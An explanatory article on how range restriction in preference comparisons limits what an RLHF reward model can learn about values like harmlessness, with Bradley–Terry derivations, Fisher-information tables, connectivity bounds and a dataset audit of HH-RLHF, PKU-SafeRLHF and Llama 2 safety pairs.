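# Range restriction in preference comparisons and the values a reward model can learn

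## Preference comparisons and the meaning of range restriction

A reward model is a computer model that scores a piece of text according to how much people would like it. Companies that build chatbots use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare responses to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer, the reward model learns to predict their picks, and a language model then learns to write responses that score highly. What the reward model can learn about human values depends on which responses people had to choose between.

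If every response in a comparison is harmless, a reader's choice can't reveal whether the reader cares about harm. In *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture from his course on RLHF, Lambert presents two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, one by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and one by ChatGPT. One poem keeps to strict rhyming couplets, while the other is looser. Choosing between them may reveal a taste for rhyme, but a reader who loathes dangerous content has the same reasons for picking either poem as a reader who is indifferent to it. Collecting more comparisons like this one, or using more careful readers, wouldn't change that.

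Psychologists who study tests have long dealt with a milder version of this problem, which they call range restriction. It occurs when a variable has a narrower spread in the sample than in the population or use the conclusions are meant for. A narrower spread usually weakens the evidence. The goldfish poems are the limiting case, where the spread is zero and there is no evidence.

### From choices to scores

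A preference dataset contains prompts, each with two or more candidate responses and a record of which one an annotator, either a person or an AI system, preferred. Some developers ask annotators to grade their preferences on a scale. Lambert describes an eight-point scale without ties, which Anthropic used for early versions of Claude, and a five-point scale with a tie in the middle. He writes that almost everyone reduces such grades to one chosen and one rejected response for training.

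To get from choices to scores, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = logistic(r(A) − r(B))

Here r(A) is the score of response A, and logistic(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. If the two scores are equal, each response has a 50% chance of winning. If A is one point ahead, its chance is 73%, and if A is three points ahead, 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible.

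The score is a single number that has to combine many properties. Lambert's list includes helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness, tone, format and length. Each of these is a value dimension, a property that responses have to a lower or higher degree and that people may care about. We can picture the score as a weighted sum, with one weight for helpfulness, another for harmlessness, and so on, though a real reward model is a neural network and needn't combine them so simply. In this picture, a developer hopes to learn the weight on harmlessness from the comparisons.

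The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so a dimension matters only through its within-pair difference, which is how far apart the two compared responses are on that dimension. When they are equally harmless, the harmlessness terms cancel. This can happen even in a dataset full of harmful text. For example, one prompt might have two equally harmless refusals, and another might have two equally dangerous sets of instructions. Harmlessness varies greatly across the four responses but affects neither choice.

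### Range restriction in testing

Hunter, Schmidt and Le (2006), in *Implications of Direct and Indirect Range Restriction for Meta-Analysis Methods and Findings*, give the example of an employer who promotes staff strictly by their scores on a job knowledge test. The employer later wants to know how well the test predicts performance among everyone who applied, but has performance data only for the people who were promoted, all of whom scored high. Because their test scores differ little, most of the differences in their performance come from other things, and the test looks like a poor predictor. *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test* quotes the psychologist Cyril Burt, who called it a “time-honoured fallacy” to judge a selection exam by how well it ranks the people admitted.

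The mathematics is old. Le and Schmidt (2006) trace it to Karl Pearson in 1903, and Robert Thorndike's corrections of 1949 are still the best known. For direct selection, where the test score alone decides who gets in, the formula is

r' = u·r / √(1 + r²(u² − 1))

In this formula, r is the correlation in the full population (not the score r(A) above), r' is the correlation in the selected group, and u is the test's standard deviation in the selected group divided by its standard deviation in the full population.

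The formula follows from how selection changes the variance in performance. If both variables are scaled to have a standard deviation of 1 in the full population, the test explains r² of the variance in performance and other causes explain the remaining 1 − r². Selection multiplies the test's standard deviation by u, so the variance explained by the test falls to r²u², while the variance from other causes stays at 1 − r². The total variance is now r²u² + 1 − r², which is the expression under the root. The correlation is the standard deviation due to the test, ur, divided by the total standard deviation.

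If r = 0.50 and u = 0.3, the numerator is 0.15, the root is about 0.88, and the correlation is about 0.17, so a moderately good predictor looks nearly worthless. The formula gives zero when u = 0, but strictly that is a limit, because the correlation with something that never varies is zero divided by zero.

Simulated and real data both behave roughly as the formula predicts. Sackett, Lievens and colleagues (2007), in *A cautionary note on the effects of range restriction on predictor intercorrelations*, simulated two variables with a correlation of 0.50 and removed everyone in the bottom half on one of them. The spread of that variable fell to 0.60 of what it had been and the correlation fell to 0.33, as the formula says it should. The online textbook chapter *Direct Selection* has an example with the SAT and the ACT, two American college admission tests. The correlation between them is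 0.66 among all the test-takers in the data and 0.43 among those who scored above 1200 on the SAT, where u is 0.51. (The formula predicts 0.41.)

Researchers who study hiring disagree about how small u gets in practice. Hunter and colleagues estimate that earlier reviews used the wrong correction and so understated the correlation between general mental ability and job performance by about 25%. Paul Sackett and others argued in 2022 that u tends to be 0.90 or higher in studies that test people already in the job, according to *To correct or not to correct for range restriction*. At u = 0.90, a correlation of 0.50 falls only to 0.46. Neither position on hiring carries over to preference data, because people who hold the same job still differ in ability, whereas a language model can easily write two responses that are both entirely harmless.

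### A smaller correlation and an intact slope

A correlation measures how closely two things move together relative to all the other variation. A regression slope measures how much performance rises, on average, for each extra point on the test. Choosing people by test score doesn't change the slope. If each extra point goes with half a unit of performance among all applicants, it also goes with half a unit among the high scorers. Carretta and Ree (2021), in *Correction for Range Restriction*, cite a 1987 result by Jorge Mendoza and Michael Mumford that direct range restriction doesn't change regression slopes.

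Range restriction makes the slope estimate less precise. The slope's standard error, the typical size of the estimation error, is roughly the spread of the other causes divided by the product of the predictor's spread and the square root of the number of observations. If the predictor's spread is cut to a fraction u of its original value, keeping the same precision therefore requires 1/u² times as many observations. The numbers for a full-population correlation of 0.50 are as follows.

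| u | Correlation in the restricted sample | Slope | Observations needed for the same precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | unbiased | 1× |
| 0.9 | 0.46 | unbiased | 1.2× |
| 0.6 | 0.33 | unbiased | 2.8× |
| 0.3 | 0.17 | unbiased | 11× |
| 0.1 | 0.06 | unbiased | 100× |
| 0 | undefined (limit 0) | not identified | no number is enough |

In every row but the last, the effects of range restriction can be undone. More data will restore the precision, and anyone who knows u can invert the formula to recover 0.50 from 0.17. Neither remedy works in the last row. When everybody has the same test score, every slope fits the data equally well, and inverting the formula would mean dividing by zero. The slope is therefore not identified, meaning that even unlimited data of this kind would not determine it uniquely.

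The weight on harmlessness in a reward model corresponds to the slope, and the within-pair difference corresponds to the test score. The outcome is a choice instead of a performance rating, which changes the arithmetic slightly but hardly affects the logic. Pfaffel, Kollmayer and colleagues (2016), in *A Missing Data Approach to Correct for Direct and Indirect Range Restrictions*, studied selection where the outcome is a yes or no, such as whether a student graduates. They treated the outcomes of rejected applicants as missing data and filled them in using a logistic regression fitted to the accepted applicants. In their simulations, this recovered the full-population correlation more accurately than Thorndike's formulas did. The method can work only because the relation among accepted applicants also holds for the rejected ones.

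Correcting for range restriction assumes that the relation observed within the restricted range also holds outside it, which is a substantial assumption for preference data. Gross and Fleischman's *Restriction of Range Corrections When Both Distribution and Selection Assumptions Are Violated* gives three conditions for the classical correction: the relation is a straight line, the scatter around the line is the same everywhere, and selection depends on the predictor alone. If a dataset contains pairs in which one response is slightly ruder than the other, it may be enough to estimate how much people mind slight rudeness. Extending that line to instructions for making a weapon requires a guess about the shape of human preferences that can't be tested with those comparisons.

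The condition that selection depends on the predictor alone is easier to meet. Developers pick the pairs before annotators compare them, so the annotators' choices can't affect which pairs are included. But a developer who later discards pairs because annotators disagreed on them breaks this condition.

Selection on several things at once can change the sign of a correlation. Carretta and Ree, citing Thorndike, describe how the US Army Air Corps let 1,036 men into pilot training during the Second World War regardless of their aptitude scores. In the whole group, every test correlated positively with success. Among the men who would have met the standards in force at the end of the war, some tests had no significant correlation with success and one had a negative correlation. The formula for direct selection can't turn a positive correlation negative, but selection on a combined score can.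 When Sackett and colleagues kept only the top half on the sum of two uncorrelated variables, the correlation between them went from zero to −0.47, because a case with a low value on one variable gets through only with a high value on the other. A developer who discards responses below some overall quality bar could well create a similar trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness in the data, because the more harmful responses that survive would tend to be unusually helpful.

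### Measurement error is a separate problem

Noisy measurement also lowers correlations and is easy to confuse with range restriction. Measurement error obscures differences that are still present in the sample. Hunter and colleagues call it a simple artifact because it multiplies the correlation by a fixed factor, the square root of the measure's reliability (the share of its variance that reflects real differences). The effect of range restriction, by contrast, depends partly on how strong the correlation was to begin with.

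Random error also affects the slope differently from range restriction. Random error in the predictor pulls the slope towards zero, and collecting more data of the same quality only makes the biased estimate more precise. In preference data, the Bradley–Terry model measures scores in units of the annotators' own randomness, so careless annotators shrink the weights on every dimension together. Better ratings or better annotators fix this problem. Range restriction requires pairs that lie further apart, because a comparison of two harmless poems reveals almost nothing about the weight on harmlessness, however careful the annotator is.

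The two problems interact. Suppose someone rates responses for harmfulness, and over the full range 90% of the variance in the ratings is real and 10% is error. If the standard deviation of the real differences shrinks to 0.3 of its former size and the error stays the same, only about 45% of the remaining variance is real, and a slope estimated from these ratings is half its former size. This is why Carretta and Ree qualify the reassuring result about slopes by noting that under indirect restriction, where something other than the measured score determined selection, slopes stay the same only if the predictors are perfectly reliable. *A ’compensatory selection’ effect with standardized tests* describes the extreme case, in which the range is so narrow that all the remaining variation is measurement error and no real correlation is possible. An auditor who rates nearly identical responses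 for harm may likewise produce ratings that vary considerably, but only because of measurement error.

### The claim for reward models

Preference comparisons can identify the weight that people place on a value dimension only if some of the compared pairs differ on that dimension. If the differences are small, the weight can still be estimated, but the number of comparisons needed grows with the inverse square of their size. The estimate also applies beyond the range in the data only if people's preferences keep the same shape there. If no pair differs in harm, for example, every weight on harm fits the choices equally well, so any weight the trained reward model gives to harm must come from another source, such as the text used to pretrain its underlying language model.

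Someone who builds or evaluates a preference dataset therefore has to check how much the paired responses differ on each value the reward model is supposed to learn, and get new pairs for any value on which they hardly differ.

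## Why a dimension that never differs within a pair cannot be estimated

A short derivation makes the analogy between reward weights and regression slopes exact. In a linear reward model, the score is exactly the weighted sum pictured earlier. If φ(x, y) is the list of numbers that places a response y to a prompt x on each value dimension, the score is

r(x, y) = w·φ(x, y) = w₁φ₁(x, y) + w₂φ₂(x, y) + …

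Let φ₁ be how detailed the response is and φ₂ how harmless it is, so w₂ is the weight on harmlessness. The last layer of a neural reward model is often a weighted sum like this, over features that the earlier layers compute. *Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) applies the theory of the linear case to that layer.

### The weight drops out of the likelihood

For a linear reward, the difference between the scores of two responses A and B is w·d, where d = φ(x, A) − φ(x, B) is the list of within-pair differences. The Bradley–Terry model then becomes

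P(A preferred to B) = logistic(w·d) = logistic(w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + …)

As Shen and colleagues observe, this is ordinary logistic regression with the differences as predictors. If A and B are equally harmless, d₂ = 0, and the term w₂d₂ is zero for any value of w₂. If that is true of every pair, the probability of the annotators' choices does not depend on w₂. A reward model with w₂ = 5, which strongly favours harmless responses, then fits those choices exactly as well as one with w₂ = −5, which strongly favours harmful ones.

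Training can't determine w₂. Each comparison changes the weights by an amount proportional to (h − p)·d, where h is 1 if A won and 0 if it lost, and p is the probability the model gave to A winning. The second entry of d is always zero, so w₂ stays at its starting value. Developers often add a penalty on large weights, which would pull w₂ to zero, but that zero would result from the penalty and provide no information about the annotators.

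Some developers skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons, a method known as direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO has the same problem. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) points out that the DPO objective also depends only on differences between the two responses, so changing the parameters in some directions doesn't affect it. The paper restricts its analysis to the remaining directions, which it calls the identifiable subspace.

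### How much information a pair carries

Statisticians measure how precisely data can determine a parameter by its Fisher information. Roughly, this is how sharply the fit worsens as the parameter moves away from its best value. For the linear Bradley–Terry model, it is a matrix with one row and one column per dimension, and Shen and colleagues give it as

I = Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) dᵢdᵢᵀ

The sum runs over the pairs. The entry of dᵢdᵢᵀ in row j and column k is the difference on dimension j times the difference on dimension k. The factor pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) is the variance of the outcome, and it arises because (h − p)·d is the slope of the log-likelihood for one pair. It peaks at 0.25 when both responses are equally likely to win and falls towards zero as one becomes certain to win, so the responses in a pair can also differ too much to be useful. In a large dataset, the inverse of I approximates the covariance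 matrix of the estimated weights, and the square root of each of its diagonal entries is the standard error of one weight.

If d₂ = 0 in every pair, every term in the sum has zeros throughout its second row and second column. So does the total, and a matrix with a row of zeros has no inverse. Even a hundred million such comparisons would provide no information about w₂. In a Bayesian analysis, a normal prior with variance σ² adds 1/σ² to each diagonal entry of I, which makes the matrix invertible, but the variance of w₂ after seeing the data is still σ².

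Error guarantees for reward learning have the same gap. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) bounds the error of the maximum-likelihood estimate in a norm that weights each direction by how much the training pairs differ along it, plus a small constant. If the pairs never differ in harmlessness, even a large error in w₂ adds almost nothing to the error measured in this norm. A reward model can therefore have a tight bound of this kind and still have the wrong sign on harmlessness.

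### From 5,000 informative pairs to none

Most datasets will lie somewhere between full information and none. Suppose the true weight on harmlessness is 1, and m of 10,000 pairs are informative, meaning that the two responses differ by one unit of harmlessness and in no other relevant way. The more harmless response wins an informative pair with probability logistic(1) = 0.731, so each informative pair contributes 0.731 × 0.269 = 0.197 to the Fisher information. The standard error of the estimated weight is therefore 1/√(0.197m).

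| Informative pairs among the 10,000 | Fisher information | Standard error | Approximate 95% range of estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 983 | 0.03 | 0.94 to 1.06 |
| 1,000 | 197 | 0.07 | 0.86 to 1.14 |
| 100 | 20 | 0.23 | 0.56 to 1.44 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.71 | −0.40 to 2.40 |
| 0 | 0 | unbounded | any value |

The total of 10,000 doesn't enter the calculation. A hundred informative pairs are enough for a usable estimate, whether they make up the whole dataset or 1% of it, so a fairly small number of well-chosen pairs can do a lot to repair a dataset. With only ten informative pairs, though, an estimate could easily have the wrong sign.

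The standard error for ten pairs is too small, because the formula assumes a large sample. In this simple case, the estimated weight is the logarithm of the ratio of wins to losses. If the more harmless response wins seven of the ten comparisons, the estimate is 0.85, and if it wins nine, the estimate is 2.20. About 4% of the time it will win all ten, and then the best-fitting weight is infinite.

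Small differences can limit the information about harmlessness as much as rare ones. If all 10,000 pairs differ in harmlessness by only a tenth of a unit, the Fisher information is about 25, the same as if 127 pairs differed by a full unit and the rest did not differ at all. An auditor who counted the pairs with any difference in harmlessness would report 100% for the first dataset and 1.27% for the second.

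### Dimensions that move together

The calculation above assumed that informative pairs differ in nothing else. In practice, harmless responses may also tend to be more polite, and then the annotators' choices have two possible explanations.

Suppose the differences in harmlessness and politeness have the same spread and a correlation of ρ across the pairs. If we treat p(1 − p) as roughly constant, the Fisher information is proportional to a matrix with 1 on the diagonal and ρ off it. The inverse of this matrix gives the variance of each estimated weight, which is 1/(1 − ρ²) times what it would be if the two dimensions were uncorrelated. For ρ = 0.95, the variance is about 10 times as large and the standard error about 3.2 times as large. With 5,000 pairs, we can estimate the weight on harmlessness about as precisely as we could with 490 pairs if the dimensions were uncorrelated.

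The estimate of the sum of the two weights has about half the variance it would have if the dimensions were uncorrelated, because nearly every pair tests both together, but the estimate of their difference has 20 times the variance. The comparisons therefore show that people like responses that are harmless and polite, but give very little information about how much of this is due to harmlessness. At ρ = 1 they give none, so the weight on harmlessness is not identified even if every pair differs in harmlessness.

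The weights can be estimated only if no direction v, meaning no combination of changes to the weights, has v·d = 0 in every pair. Checking the dimensions one at a time therefore isn't enough. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) calls this requirement the usual full-rank condition for a linear Bradley–Terry reward. With k dimensions, it takes at least k pairs with linearly independent differences. The paper's own model lets annotators declare two options incomparable because each is better in some respect, and is meant to recover several reward functions at once. This requires at least k(k + 1)/2 distinct differences, which for ten dimensions is 55 rather than 10.

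### Why variation between prompts does not help

In the dataset described earlier, some pairs consist of two refusals and others of two equally dangerous sets of instructions. If each kind makes up half of the pairs and we score refusals 1 and dangerous instructions 0, harmlessness has a standard deviation of 0.5 across the responses, the largest possible on a scale from 0 to 1. The Fisher information about its weight is still zero because the two responses in each pair have the same harmlessness score.

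To see why, add to the reward any quantity c(x) that depends only on the prompt. The difference between two responses to that prompt becomes

[r(x, A) + c(x)] − [r(x, B) + c(x)] = r(x, A) − r(x, B)

and c(x) has gone. In the dataset just described, harmlessness is a quantity of this kind, because anyone who knows the prompt knows how harmless both responses are.

Losing c(x) usually doesn't matter, because a language model chooses among responses to the same prompt and doesn't need to know whether one prompt deserves a higher score than another. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, note that adding a prompt-only term changes neither the Bradley–Terry probabilities nor the best behaviour under the usual RLHF objective. But harmlessness depends only on the prompt in these training pairs, and later it will also depend on the response. When the language model can answer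 a question about explosives with either a refusal or a recipe, the reward model has to rank the two, and its training comparisons contain no information about which is less harmful.

Absolute ratings don't have this limitation, because they can be compared across prompts. Suppose people rate each response from 0 to 10 and give the refusals an 8 and the dangerous instructions a 2. A reward model fitted directly to these ratings would attribute the six-point difference to harm. But if the raters found the topic of explosives unpleasant and marked down every response to prompts about it, the prompts would account for part of the difference, and the model would overestimate the effect of harm.

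Lee and colleagues analyse this trade-off. They assume that each rating is the sum of a part the model can learn, an arbitrary part that depends only on the prompt, and noise. They compare value regression, which fits the ratings themselves, with value difference regression, which fits the differences between ratings of responses to the same prompt. With linear rewards, the only weight directions that fitting differences cannot identify are those that add the same value to every response to a prompt. In return, the arbitrary part cancels and causes no bias.

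Fitting the ratings directly can do better when informative pairs are rare, provided the model of the ratings is correct. One of their examples has a single prompt and a feature equal to 1 for a common kind of response and 2 for a rare kind. If 1% of responses are of the rare kind, only about 2% of randomly drawn pairs contain one of each. But the ratings of common responses are informative even without a rare response to compare them with, because under the model their average is exactly the weight times 1. If everyone's ratings might also include an unknown constant, the weight could not be estimated from those ratings alone, and the advantage would disappear.

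Their simulations show the same pattern. They generated 200 contexts with eight rated actions each, where the true value depended on one feature that rarely differed between actions in the same context. They then measured regret, the value lost by choosing the action the fitted model scores highest. Without any prompt-specific shift, fitting the ratings themselves gave lower regret in all eight instances at every nonzero rate of difference they tried. When the feature took its less common value only 2% of the time, a large enough prompt-specific shift reversed the result.

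Lee and colleagues also tested both methods on language model responses, using 800 training prompts, 200 held-out prompts and ratings from three existing reward models. Fitting differences had significantly lower regret for all three reward models when there were at least 64 rated responses per prompt. With 512 per prompt, regret was 9.7% to 24% lower. Few preference datasets have close to 64 responses per prompt, so this is weak evidence about the pairs that developers usually collect. Both methods also use squared errors on numerical ratings, and they leave the Bradley–Terry case to future work. Prompt-only terms still cancel in that case, because the cancellation depends only on taking differences, but the balance between bias and precision may not be the same.

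A developer who wants to keep comparisons can add some absolute information. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) studies a model in which each response has an average reward and a standard deviation. Comparisons alone determine neither the level of the rewards nor the common scale of the averages and standard deviations. The paper proves that both can be identified given the probability that each response's reward exceeds each of two fixed thresholds.

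Alternatively, annotators can compare responses to different prompts, so that the prompt-specific part no longer cancels automatically. Shen and colleagues found that such comparisons made learning more efficient in most of their experiments, though they used existing reward models in place of human annotators. People may find it much harder to judge whether a good poem is better than a good answer to a tax question, and their choices could partly reflect which prompt they prefer.

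### Connectivity

A neural reward model may not have a single weight on harmlessness, so there may be no matrix entry to inspect. But we can still ask whether two reward functions could agree on all the training pairs and disagree on pairs that matter later. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) quantify this with a measure they call connectivity.

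Let P be the distribution of training comparisons, Q the distribution of test comparisons, and H the set of reward functions that the model can represent. For a reward function f, write Δf for f(x, A) − f(x, B), the score difference it assigns to a pair. In its general form, connectivity is

λ(P, Q; H) = inf E_P[(Δf − Δg)²] / E_Q[(Δf − Δg)²]

where E_P and E_Q are averages over the training and test comparisons, and the infimum (the smallest value that the ratio takes or approaches) is over all f and g in H that disagree somewhere at test. The numerator is how much f and g disagree about the training pairs, and the denominator is how much they disagree about the test pairs. Connectivity is the ratio for the worst choice of f and g. If the training and test comparisons have the same distribution, it is 1. (For test responses drawn independently for each prompt, Pukdee and colleagues divide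 instead by the average within-prompt variance of f − g. That is half the denominator above, so the number doubles.)

Suppose no training pair differs in harmlessness. Let f score responses by detail alone, and let g be f plus a large bonus for harmlessness. Then f and g assign the same score difference to every training pair, so the numerator is zero. If some test pairs differ in harmlessness, the denominator is positive and connectivity is zero.

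The name "connectivity" makes most sense when there is just one prompt and a fixed list of responses, each with its own score. The responses can then be drawn as points in a graph, with a line between any two that annotators compare. If the responses split into two groups with no line between them, raising every score in one group by the same amount changes no comparison, and connectivity is zero. In this setting, connectivity is proportional to the Fiedler value, a standard measure of how well connected a graph is. *ResponseRank* (2025) makes the related point that when a reward model works from features of the text, its scores are comparable only between items or features that similar training comparisons connect. If annotators only ever compare poems with poems and programs with programs, their comparisons don't determine how a poem should score against a program.

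For linear rewards, connectivity reduces to the smallest eigenvalue of

Σ_Q^(−1/2) Σ_P Σ_Q^(−1/2)

where Σ_P is the average of ddᵀ over the training pairs and Σ_Q is its average over the test pairs. Apart from the factor p(1 − p), Σ_P is the Fisher information per pair. The two outer factors rescale the space so that the test pairs have the same spread in every direction, and the smallest eigenvalue is then the spread of the training pairs in the direction where they differ least.

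In the earlier example where 100 of 10,000 training pairs differ by one unit of harmlessness, the average squared difference is 0.01. If half the test pairs differ by one unit, the test average is 0.5. Connectivity is then the ratio of the two, 0.02, if the other dimensions are better covered and uncorrelated with harmlessness. In the earlier example with politeness, where the differences have a correlation of 0.95, connectivity is 0.05 if the two dimensions are uncorrelated at test. If their correlation and spreads are the same at test as in training, connectivity is 1, because being unable to separate harmlessness from politeness does no damage as long as they stay correlated in this way.

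Connectivity determines how errors on the training pairs carry over to the test pairs. It follows from the definition that the squared disagreement between any two functions in H is at most 1/λ times as large at test as in training. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model makes the error on the training pairs small, and this leads to the bound proved by Pukdee and colleagues:

E_Q[(Δr̂ − Δr*)²] ≲ (1/λ) · (1/c_B) · (R + M_B √(log(2/δ)/n))

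Here r̂ is the learned reward, r* is the true reward and n is the number of comparisons. R measures how flexible H is by how well its functions could fit random labels on the same pairs. The constants c_B and M_B depend only on the maximum size of the scores. The bound holds up to a constant factor, with probability at least 1 − δ, if the annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model and r* is in H.

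Everything after 1/λ typically shrinks as n grows, so more data will eventually compensate for low connectivity unless λ is zero, in which case the bound is infinite for every n. At λ = 0.02, the bound is 50 times what it would be at λ = 1. Since R usually shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, offsetting that increase would take 2,500 times as many pairs. This is conservative, because the Fisher information for the linear example implies that 50 times as many would be enough. The bound is therefore more useful for showing which way the error moves when connectivity falls than for deciding how many pairs to collect.

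A reward model still ranks two responses correctly if the error in their score difference is smaller than the true difference. Pukdee and colleagues use this to show that test accuracy is at least the share of test pairs whose true scores differ by k or more, minus a penalty proportional to 1/(k²λ), with k chosen to make this bound as high as possible. Pairs that people feel strongly about are therefore the last to be misranked as the connectivity λ declines, but at zero connectivity this guarantee disappears as well.

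An experiment with 16 synthetic items and small neural networks kept the true reward fixed and varied which items tended to appear as the rejected response. Accuracy was reliably poor when connectivity was very low, but high connectivity didn't guarantee good accuracy. Connectivity has also been computed for four public preference datasets. For a large neural network, finding the worst f and g is hard, but a linear model provides a useful warning. Because connectivity is an infimum over functions in H, enlarging H can only lower it or leave it unchanged. If it is zero for a linear model on some set of features, it is also zero for any richer model that includes that linear one.

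### What a constant dimension can still reveal

There is one way for a dimension that never differs within a pair to affect the comparisons. It may change how much another dimension counts. Let t be how detailed a response is and h be 1 if it is harmless and 0 if it is dangerous, and suppose that

r = w_h·h + w_t·t + w_ht·h·t

If both responses in a pair have the same h, the first term cancels and the score difference is (w_t + w_ht·h) times the difference in detail. The weight on detail is w_t in dangerous pairs and w_t + w_ht in harmless ones. Variation between prompts therefore helps here, because w_t and w_ht can be identified separately from a dataset with both kinds of pair, provided the responses differ in detail within both kinds of pair.

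Economists face the same problem when they model choices such as whether to travel by car, bus or train. A traveller's income is the same whichever option they pick, so it can't have a single coefficient. According to the documentation of Stata, a statistics program, such a variable instead gets a separate coefficient for every alternative except one, because only relative utilities matter. Income can make the car more attractive relative to the bus, and economists can estimate that effect from people's choices.

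The interaction can be informative in preference data. Suppose annotators prefer the more detailed of two harmless responses, giving detail a weight of 1, and the vaguer of two dangerous responses, giving detail a weight of −0.5. Then w_t = −0.5 and w_ht = 1.5, and a developer could reasonably infer that the annotators dislike dangerous detail. But these comparisons don't determine w_h. With w_h = 5, a detailed harmless answer scores 6 and a vague dangerous one scores 0. With w_h = −5, the detailed harmless answer scores −4, below the vague dangerous one, which still scores 0. Both settings predict every training comparison equally well.

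If all the pairs are harmless, even the interaction cannot be estimated, because h = 1 for every response and only the sum w_t + w_ht is identified. That sum measures how much detail matters among harmless responses. Applying it to dangerous ones would assume, for example, that people prefer more detailed weapon instructions.

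## Checking which dimensions differ in an existing dataset

A developer can measure the within-pair differences in a preference dataset directly. This takes only the responses, so it can happen before anyone pays annotators to choose between them. An audit covers one value dimension at a time, in six steps:

1. Name the dimension and its scale. Harmlessness could be a yes-or-no label or a set of grades from harmless to very dangerous. With a yes-or-no label, a crude insult and a bomb recipe count as equal if both fall on the unsafe side.
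2. Score every response on that scale, or a large random sample of them. People can do this, or an AI judge can, if the auditor has first checked its scores against people's on a few hundred responses. Whoever does the scoring shouldn't know which response the annotator chose.
3. Subtract one score from the other within each pair and tabulate the differences.
4. Count the informative pairs, and add up the squared differences too, because pairs that barely differ carry much less information.
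5. Correlate these differences with other differences between the same responses, such as length, politeness and whether the response is a refusal.
6. Compare the spread with the spread in use. This means sampling several responses to realistic prompts from the language model that the reward model will train, scoring them in the same way, and computing the differences between responses to the same prompt. The typical difference in the training pairs divided by the typical difference in use plays the role of u in the hiring example.

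If u is 0.2, the developer needs about 25 times as many comparisons as they would if the pairs varied as much as the responses in use. The measured value of u also goes out of date as the language model changes. According to *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on its chatbot, a reward model's accuracy can quickly degrade when the chatbot produces new kinds of responses, so Meta collected comparisons from the latest version before each round of training.

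### Counting safe and unsafe responses

The simplest audit is to label each response safe or unsafe, then sort the pairs into mixed, both safe, and both unsafe. Only the mixed pairs give information about how safety, as labeled, affects preferences. In Meta's safety data for Llama 2, 18% of the pairs were mixed, 47% had two safe responses, and 35% had two unsafe ones.

*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) provides figures for making the same count in two public datasets. HH-RLHF is Anthropic's "Helpful and Harmless" dataset, and PKU-SafeRLHF is a safety dataset with separate judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, labelled the responses as safe or unsafe, and the paper kept only the pairs in which the chosen response was safe and the rejected one unsafe. Subtracting the share kept from the whole gives the share of all other pairs in each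 dataset, assuming that the filter removed pairs for no other reason.

| Dataset | Safe response chosen over unsafe | Unsafe response chosen over safe | Both safe | Both unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's safety data (2023) | 18% | excluded | 47% | 35% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 16.0% | 0.3% | 1.8% | 81.9% |
| HH-RLHF | 8.0% | 1.8% | 85.4% | 4.8% |

Mixed pairs are a minority in both public datasets. Most comparisons in PKU-SafeRLHF are between two unsafe responses, while most in HH-RLHF are between two safe ones. PKU-SafeRLHF includes safety labels for both responses (*Self-supervised Attribute-aware Dynamic Preference Ranking Alignment*, 2025), so anyone can repeat its count without a judge.

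Precision depends on the number of informative pairs, so even a small share of a large dataset can be enough. The 8.0% in HH-RLHF is 3,969 pairs, far more than the hundred that gave a usable estimate in the earlier example. But "safe" covers many things. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Colaço Carr et al., 2024) sorts the prompts crowdworkers used to provoke harmful responses for HH-RLHF into ten clusters, including racist language, theft, privacy, violence and drugs. A developer who wants the reward model to learn about privacy needs to count the mixed pairs that concern privacy, and there may be few of them.

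Meta excluded from its dataset every pair in which the annotator had preferred an unsafe response to a safe one, reasoning that people will prefer safer responses. In every remaining pair with one safe and one unsafe response, the annotator preferred the safe one. The best-fitting weight on safety is therefore infinite, and we can't tell from the data how often annotators would give up safety for something else. The weight reflects Meta's preference more than the annotators', though the policy may be sensible for a company that wants a safe chatbot.

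Informative pairs can be much more common. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) compares people's preferences between medical answers with clinicians' ratings of the same answers. In 46.0% of 5,162 comparisons, the clinicians rated the preferred answer no higher on harmlessness than the other, and in 4.0% of all comparisons they rated it lower. So about 42% of the pairs were ties and 58% were informative. People preferred the safer answer in about 93% of the informative pairs. Most of the 46.0% were ties, in which people could not have chosen a safer answer, but the paper presents the whole figure as evidence that preference is a poor proxy for safety.

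### Errors in the scores

A judge's mistakes can create differences that aren't there. Suppose a judge mislabels 5% of responses at random, and no pair in the dataset is really mixed. It will still report 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 9.5% of the pairs as mixed, which is almost the figure for HH-RLHF. More generally, if the error rate is e and q = 2e(1 − e), then

reported share = D(1 − q) + (1 − D)q

where D is the true share of mixed pairs. An auditor who has measured e can solve this for D.

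The annotators' choices also help check whether mixed pairs, those with one safe and one unsafe response, are real or come from labelling errors. Random errors are as likely to affect chosen responses as rejected ones, so the safe response should win in about half of the falsely mixed pairs. In HH-RLHF, the split is 8.0% safe winners to 1.8% unsafe winners, so most of its mixed pairs are probably real.

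People can also disagree with a judge about what counts as harmful. Chehbouni and colleagues read 4,200 chosen responses from the harmless part of HH-RLHF, where crowdworkers had picked the less harmful of two responses, and classified 43.7% of them as harmful. GPT-4o-mini classified 6.6% of the chosen responses in its sample as unsafe. Sampling may explain part of the gap, because the harmless part is only about 27% of HH-RLHF. If GPT-4o-mini's sample came from the whole dataset, and the helpful part contains nothing harmful, the human count implies that about 12% of chosen responses are harmful, which is still almost twice GPT-4o-mini's figure.

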